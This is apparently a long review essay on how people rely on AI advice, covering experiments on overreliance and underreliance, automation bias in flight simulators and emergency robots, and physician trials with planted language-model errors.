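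The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling those participants how accurate the AI was overall would probably have helped little, since they needed to know which answers to doubt. The same information might have helped the physicians a lot, because they followed CORA too rarely.

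In the two-stage design, answering first may change how people treat the advice. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the case and the AI's prediction together, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, so two-stage experiments may make everyday reliance look more sensible than it is. The experiments are also often unrepresentative in other ways. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

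### Trust ratings and browser logs

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than measuring how they rely on it, but their answers predict their behaviour poorly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, people who reported more trust followed the AI's verdicts more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so trust accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. People who trusted it less also made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

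People sometimes rate an AI assistant as unreliable and still follow its advice. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants rated a misleading assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. A survey alone would have suggested that they were safely on their guard. The ratings show that participants had noticed something was wrong, but they are a poor guide to how many of the assistant's errors participants would accept.

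Researchers can also watch what people do while they work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people complete three tasks with a chatbot set up to give plausible false information. Participants ranked survival equipment for the moon and the desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by how many planted errors remained in the final answer. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting during the tasks.

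Five patterns of behaviour were associated with overreliance. In a trip-planning task, for example, people who overrelied heavily pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who overrelied little pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. None of the heavy overreliers began a task with a stretch of careful reading.

In the ranking task, some people paused for a long time and then typed and deleted text in the chat window. Surprisingly, this pattern occurred among people with high overreliance and never among those with low overreliance. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but they were checking the chatbot's answer by asking the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its mistakes. Although only nine participants showed the pattern, it suggests that software that counts follow-up questions as a sign of vigilance could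 classify overreliant people as vigilant.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can have other causes. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, so frequent pasting could reflect time pressure as much as their opinion of the chatbot. The instructions also told them to complete the tasks with the chatbot and take the experiment seriously, or they might be paid less. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, so these patterns can guide further research, but a company could not yet use them to test its users.

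### Long answers and questions without an answer key

CORA chose one option from a list, and the physician could accept or reject it. Most chatbot answers aren't a single choice like this. If a chatbot writes a four-page business plan with sound reasoning and one badly wrong tax rate, a user might copy the structure, rewrite the introduction and keep the tax rate. RAIR and RSR can't score this case, because it has no single first answer, piece of advice or switch. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that influence can also build up over a conversation, so that an early suggestion shapes the user's later questions.

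They propose measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, or comparing the meaning of the two sentence by sentence. These methods can show how much someone relied on the chatbot, but not whether they should have. In the business plan, it was sensible to keep the chatbot's structure but not its tax rate, and only someone who knows the correct rate could tell.

For tasks with no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest checking whether the user achieved their goal. They would call it overreliance when a person relies on the model and does not achieve it. The objection about luck applies to this definition. Someone who takes a chatbot's sensible advice to accept a job, and loses the job six months later when the company goes bankrupt, would count as having overrelied.

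*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looks at what people ask for rather than judging the outcome. It distinguishes requests for the AI to make a personal judgment, such as whether a manager's criticism was unfair, from requests for help thinking it through, such as what might make criticism fair or unfair. In 140,834 messages donated by 52 people, the odds that a personal question was of the first kind rose by about 40 per cent a year for the same person. Participants also tended to underestimate how often they asked such questions, which is another reason to be wary of self-reports.

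Handing over a judgment is not necessarily overreliance, though, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim that it is. Chat records show what users say next but omit most of their beliefs and later decisions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, the log will rarely show whether she did, and there is no answer key for whether she should have.

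## Whether people rely on AI too much or too little

Experiments in which researchers know the correct answers find that people rely on AI both too much and too little. Participants copy most of a chatbot's mistakes in some experiments, and in others they reject good advice from a system that is better at the task than they are. The argument that incompetent AI is dangerous depends on overreliance being common, at least where errors cause serious harm.

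### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduce the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest. They looked for it in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total.

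The participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the questions. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short justification. Participants with access consulted it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

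| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Average confidence was 65.3 out of 100 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's effect, though. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of by themselves, so some of those who appeared to follow it would have given the same answer anyway, and nobody recorded what people thought before consulting it. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.3 points. People consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those questions, so if it made no difference to the rest, accuracy on the consulted questions fell by about 27 points. On that estimate, only about a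 third of the wrong answers that people followed replaced a right one.

More surprisingly, having the chatbot made people slightly more accurate on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. That error rate implies that participants with the chatbot scored around 51 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for those without it. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have helped whenever it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. But confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy, which suggests that users may not notice when to check its answers.

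### Film trivia and "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

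In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult the model. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time, participants declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

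Those two experiments are weaker evidence of overreliance than they look. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so a participant who had no idea what colour the uniform was lost nothing by typing in the model's suggestion. The next experiment provides stronger evidence because it also measured confidence and accuracy. Without AI, and with no money at stake, participants got 28 per cent of the questions right and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, they got 10 per cent right and rated their confidence at 75.9.

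Marcoccia and colleagues point out that, given the fall from 28 to 10 per cent, some participants must have abandoned answers they knew, or could have reached, for a wrong suggestion from the AI.

Other participants in the same experiment earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore made money on average only when a participant was more likely to be right than wrong. Participants without AI already guessed too often. They declined 21 per cent of the questions and got 33 per cent right, which works out at a loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. Those with AI declined 2 per cent, got 17 per cent right and lost about 38 cents.

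Money did make people more careful. They asked for the AI's advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their accuracy with AI available rose from 10 to 17 per cent. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results, with similar results. The share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35 to 1 per cent without money at stake, and from 39 to 7 per cent with it.

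### Whether it made sense to follow

Both teams made their AI wrong far more often than a person would normally expect. Someone who has asked chatbots hundreds of questions and found most of the answers good has a reason to accept the next one. If an experimenter then secretly swaps in bad answers, that person will be fooled, just as a pharmacy's customers would be if someone secretly changed the labels.

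Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said a next step for the research is to study when outsourcing one's thinking is a good idea.

The third experiment partly answers the objection. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. If people had followed the chatbot only because they believed it was accurate, seeing it fail should have made them less willing to follow it. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without pay or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. But each person had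 the chatbot for only six questions, and participants across the three experiments consulted it about half the time, so a typical person saw three or four of its answers, which isn't much evidence for changing a habit.

The same experiment contains a better reply, which Shaw and Nave don't spell out. Each participant answered one question without the chatbot, which gives a baseline for each group:

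| Group | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

People who had no particular reason to try were right less than half the time alone, so it was reasonable for them to rely on a chatbot that was right half the time. People who did try were right 64 per cent of the time, and the chatbot didn't help them on average. Many participants in the first group could evidently have done better than the chatbot by thinking harder. Their lack of effort is understandable for a puzzle in an experiment that pays nothing extra, but a pharmacist who did the same would be relying on AI too much.

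Marcoccia and colleagues made their AI wrong on purpose because following good advice is usually rational. They argue that when the advice is bad, the result can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This argument doesn't quite work, because whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what the person could know at the time, and nobody told the participants that the model was bad at films. Better models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed on the hardest of the six questions but often got the others right, so a participant used to those models would have had some grounds for confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

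Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They gave 917 people three rounds of three questions about YouTube videos. Some had an AI assistant that gave good answers throughout, while others had one that gave good answers in the first two rounds and plausible but false ones in the third. The videos were on the same screen, and none was longer than five minutes.

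Skipping the video worked well while the assistant was reliable. On the longer videos, people who had the assistant and didn't watch the relevant part got about 85 per cent of the questions right, compared with 86 per cent for people who watched it without an assistant. When the assistant became unreliable, accuracy among those who hadn't watched the relevant part dropped to around 20 per cent, but their confidence barely changed. Those who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 points below people without AI.

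It would be harsh to say that the participants who skipped the video trusted the assistant too much, since it had earned their trust over six questions. They had no way to notice that it had changed without doing the task themselves.

### Good advice that people turn down

Long before chatbots, psychologists worried that people relied on algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this *algorithm aversion*, meaning a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's in structured tasks, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. The two findings are compatible, because someone can trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust after it makes a mistake. The participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment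 don't fit algorithm aversion very well, though. After feedback showed them the chatbot's mistakes, they became more selective about its answers without rejecting more of the good ones.

The largest body of evidence for underreliance is in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), by Berger, Analytis and colleagues. The paper combines ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting re-arrests. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When people initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

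For every 100 decisions, those rates come to roughly this:

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | 56 | Nothing to resolve |
| Right | Different | 21 | 7 switched to the right answer, 14 did not |
| Wrong | Same | 10 | Nobody to catch the error |
| Wrong | Different | 13 | 3 switched to the wrong answer, 10 did not |

People missed 14 chances to correct themselves for every three times the AI led them astray. The cases weren't simply too hard for them, either. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. This second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right, twice as often as the people who had received its advice and already had an answer of their own to defend. (The second person was also much worse at rejecting the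 AI's errors, but there were fewer of those.)

The table also shows how much the results depend on what counts as following the AI. Shaw and Nave count every case in which the final answer matches the chatbot's, regardless of what the person would have answered without it. By that method, the people in these ten datasets "followed" about 82 per cent of the AI's right answers and 55 per cent of its wrong ones, and they no longer look stubborn.

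Experts can also rely on AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players worked with AI agents that other participants had built. On one type of question, each human team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities for help, while wrong suggestions misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. They did worst when one agent gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other was right, failing to take up the right suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time.

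On the other type of question, an agent could buzz in and answer by itself unless the team had muted it. Here the same players, who had been slow to take an agent's advice when they had an answer of their own, tended to rely on the agents too much. In hindsight, 73 per cent of their decisions to mute an agent came too late, often after it had already lost them points. They muted too early in 18 per cent of cases, but by a wide margin.

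### Doing worse than the AI alone

If people used AI advice well, a person with an AI should do at least as well as whichever of them is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 to test this. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

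The loss came from experiments in which the AI was better at the task than the person (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). One team got both results with the same set-up. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the figures were 73, 81 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

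Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a set of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, extracts the results and updates the analysis. Across 420 papers, the advantage of people working with AI over people alone is similar (*g* = 0.53). The shortfall against the better of people alone and AI alone is, if anything, larger (*g* = −0.35). But only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI's performance alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the data.

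These averages don't show how often people accepted wrong advice. But accepting every answer would have matched the AI's score, so anyone who saw the AI's complete answers and still did worse than the AI must have changed more of them from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides all the numbers needed for this calculation. In its experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so their accuracy was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9 per cent, 11 points lower than if they had always followed the AI. They also followed 61 per cent of the wrong advice. Like the dermatology physicians, they appear to rely on the AI too little when judged by overall accuracy and too much when judged by how often they followed wrong advice.

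### Chatbots that did better without their users

Participants in the used-car experiment could have matched the AI's score by agreeing with it every time. People who have to describe a problem to a chatbot themselves can't always do this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. Doctors helped to write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Some participants used a chatbot based on a model from OpenAI, Meta or Cohere, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

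| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the comparison group. This result doesn't support the stronger claim in the researchers' summary that people are better off not using chatbots.

Some of the gap between 94.9 and 34.5 per cent was probably underreliance, with users ignoring a correct diagnosis from the chatbot, but bad answers could also have contributed. Bean and colleagues report that the chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations and that people struggled with them. They also found that answers changed dramatically with the user's wording, for example when someone mentioned that a headache had come on "suddenly". A user who leaves out that word may get a bad answer and follow it. In the table, this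 would look the same as ignoring a good answer, although this user relied on the chatbot too much, if anything.

The models have improved a lot since, and a newer one might respond with questions about the headache unprompted. But the study still gives reason to doubt that people should defer to whichever party scores higher alone, because a model's solo score measures its answers to a complete, well-written case, which a worried person at home does not type.

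### Which version of the premise the evidence supports

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from counting different things. A fairer comparison looks only at right answers that people gave up, or would have given without AI, when the AI was wrong. The first three rows below are rough estimates from group averages, and the physicians are the dermatology group who used CORA:

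| Task | Did people answer before seeing the AI's answer? | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Film details, advice shown automatically, no money at stake | No | About 74% |
| Film details, advice shown automatically, money at stake | No | About 48% |
| Reasoning puzzles, when people consulted the chatbot | No | About 59% |
| Dermatology questions, physicians | Yes | 35% |
| Ten datasets of mixed tasks | Yes | 20% |

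People who had already committed themselves to an answer were much harder to mislead. This fits an older finding, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, that people with an opinion typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. Commitment would also explain why the same people miss so much good advice, since they defend their wrong answers as well as their right ones. The comparison doesn't prove that answering first makes the difference, because the rows also differ in the people, the tasks and the kind of AI, and a faint memory of a film is easier to give up than a diagnosis. But if it does, that matters for the critics' case, because people usually ask a chatbot a question before they have worked out an answer.

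The evidence suggests that people are bad at telling an AI's wrong answers from its right ones, and that when they ask it before thinking for themselves, they adopt most of its plausible mistakes, including some they could have caught. The broader claim that people rely on AI more than its reliability warrants is false, or at least unproven, because people who have already formed their own judgment mostly rely too little on an AI that is better at the task.

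There is also some support for Bundy and Smith's explanation that people think too highly of machines. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The odds were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. But pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, so attention and effort probably matter as well as belief.

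The narrower premise is enough for the critics' argument only in some situations. A parent who asks a chatbot what dose to give and doesn't check the bottle relies on it too much even if it is right 95 per cent of the time, because reading the label takes ten seconds and an overdose could be serious. A physician who accepts diagnoses from a system that is right more than twice as often as she is may adopt as large a share of its errors as the parent does, but her patients would probably be worse off if she stopped using it.

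## Automation bias and why rare errors are missed

Psychologists began studying how people miss machines' mistakes decades before chatbots existed. They call one of the main causes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for information and using one's own judgment. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation, like the parent who gave a double dose of paracetamol. An omission error means missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose the chatbot gives her the correct dose but doesn't mention that the cold remedy her child has already had contains paracetamol too. If she relies on the chatbot to warn her, the child still gets too much, even though everything it wrote was true.

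Most chatbot experiments plant false statements, so they measure only commission errors. Real systems also leave things out. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which AI-generated clinical notes often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A doctor reading such a note can't catch the omission by looking for false statements.

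### Six missed events and six wrong instructions

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

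The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

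The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who made more errors of either kind tended to agree more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for watching the gauges and the map.

Even so, the aid improved their overall score. The first and last rows of this table come from Skitka's results, and the other two follow from her totals and error counts:

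| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid prevented about 11 student errors and caused about six. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally. If the errors it caused had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

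In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. Having a second person watch the display made no significant difference to either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, or training students that they must check every one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction still tells people which gauge to look at, while an unannounced event gives them no cue.

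*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and both individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because students who heard her explanation made a third fewer commission errors but still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

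### Following a robot away from the exit signs

Skitka's students had to find the aid's mistakes for themselves, whereas Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a machine that had just failed in front of them. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. Once the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

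*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform poorly. In follow-ups with a few more volunteers, only an obvious error during the emergency itself made people question the robot. Some followed it even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The main result is harder to interpret. The robot was pointing to an exit, so following it wasn't necessarily a bad choice. Since everybody followed it, the experiment can't show whether the earlier failure made people any more doubtful. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it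 to complete the experiment.

In earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that under time pressure the robot became an "authority figure", but the difference may also be that a robot on a screen is easier to ignore. The dark room is better evidence of overreliance because it is hard to see why anyone would otherwise choose it, but only a handful of people were involved.

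### Why people stop watching a system that works

Both experiments lasted about an hour or less. People who work with automation for months also face complacency, which means monitoring a system less because it usually works. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with a job they do especially badly. Engineers automate a process because a machine can control it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is working. But studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

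The usual remedies have problems too. An alarm can warn the operator of a fault, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would give operators something to look for, but they would stop trusting it. Some faults are also hard to see because the controller compensates for them, keeping the readings normal until the process is out of control.

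Bainbridge also worried that operators who rarely control the process by hand get worse at it, and then have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor an automated system less closely when its reliability is constant. In a flight simulation, forty people tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions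 it missed than people with the variable one.

This doesn't quite show that more reliable systems get less attention. Some people in the constant group had a system that was consistently poor, so its steadiness seems to have lulled them. Participants also detected failures very efficiently in half-hour sessions when monitoring was their only task, however the system behaved. They stopped watching it when they had other work, which is the normal situation for anyone who uses software to save time.

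### Whether better systems are more dangerous

Axios applies the same worry to chatbots, suggesting that if AI is accurate often enough, "people might stop fact-checking altogether". Some people conclude that better systems are more dangerous, which is true only if the loss of vigilance outweighs the fall in the error rate.

The flight experiments don't show that people miss more errors when errors are rarer. Skitka compared an imperfect aid with no aid, and the students with the aid did better. Parasuraman and colleagues compared steady reliability with changing reliability. A direct test would give people systems with different error rates and count how many errors they missed with each.

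If improving a system ever makes things worse, it probably does so when the system becomes just reliable enough that people stop checking it. A lawyer who checks every citation because the chatbot invents one in five may stop checking when it invents one in 50, and only then file a brief that cites a made-up case.

Bainbridge's point about skill supports a narrower version of the claim. Even if a better system does less harm in total, each remaining failure may be worse because the person who must handle it is out of practice.

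### Physicians with a language model

Several recent trials have tested whether professionals catch a language model's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), but for half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

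Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations of which some contained errors scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups received the same recommendations for three of the six cases, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but their design can't show whether the wrong recommendations misled physicians or just failed to help them. A physician who spotted a wrong recommendation and worked out the diagnosis alone would still tend to score lower than a colleague who had just read the right answer. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the drop came from the errors.

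A well-known study of mammograms has a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the system's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong.

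In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor its suggestions, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake on their own.

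When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not. More than two thirds of the apparent overreliance would therefore have happened anyway, presumably because the cases were hard and misled both doctors and software. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor included the correct diagnosis in a list of up to three, from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably makes the assistant look more helpful than it is.

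The only evidence here from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA from the notes of those who didn't. This counts against wholesale copying, which should have made the notes look different. The researchers didn't plant any serious mistakes, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians would have caught one.

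Another trial suggests that physicians can catch more errors when they know which recommendations to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher, although some of the gain may have come from accepting more of the good recommendations.

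The trials with planted errors are weak evidence about rare errors, because a physician who gets bad advice in half the cases has plenty of chances to become suspicious. If complacency works as it did in the flight simulator, physicians may catch a smaller share of errors when a system's error rate is low and steady, but they would also have far fewer to catch.

### Errors that are rare and hard to predict

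*Humanity's First Exam* gives some idea of which errors remain. Its 544 questions come in families of four, each with a question and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent.

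Some drop is inevitable when a model has to get 16 answers in a row right. If an error rate of 3 per cent were spread randomly over all the answers, a model would manage this only about 60 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try, and only 97.9 per cent when allowed four. Someone who doubts one of its wrong answers and asks again will usually get another wrong answer, which may look like confirmation.

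Trying the model on similar questions doesn't help much either. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four variants, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, but all 18 together made only 11 mistakes in 324 attempts on the other three.

People's sense of difficulty is a misleading guide to where models fail. Models tended to do best on the kinds of question that people found hardest, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model difficulty. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did much worse at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. A user who checks only the answers to questions she finds difficult will therefore tend to miss the models' errors. Many of the errors are also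 small, and in about 40 per cent of the failures the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

The researchers chose these questions because some model had already failed them, and more than half involve images, so the error rate on everyday questions could be quite different. But the pattern helps explain why an attentive user might still miss the errors, since repeating a question or asking a similar one gives little warning of them.

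### Whether to call it a bias

It may be unfair to call all of this bias. Ibrahim and colleagues point to "resource-rational" analyses, which treat mental effort as a scarce resource. On this view, watching a dependable system as closely as an erratic one wastes effort, at least when a missed error would do little harm. The flight simulator results fit this view quite well, because people monitored the system efficiently when they had nothing else to do.

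Checking is also less useful when the checker makes more mistakes than the machine. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people working with only pen and paper got 90.8 per cent of the original questions in each family right, a lower score than the best models achieved across all the variants. An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, similarly suggests that oversight by doctors could make care worse where AI alone is consistently better.

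This defence works better for omission errors than for commission errors. Skitka's students would have had to keep watching the gauges and the map for over an hour to catch the six events the aid failed to announce. They could have caught a wrong instruction just by looking at the gauge or the part of the map the aid had just mentioned, and they knew the gauges and map were always right. Yet they made more commission errors than omission errors.

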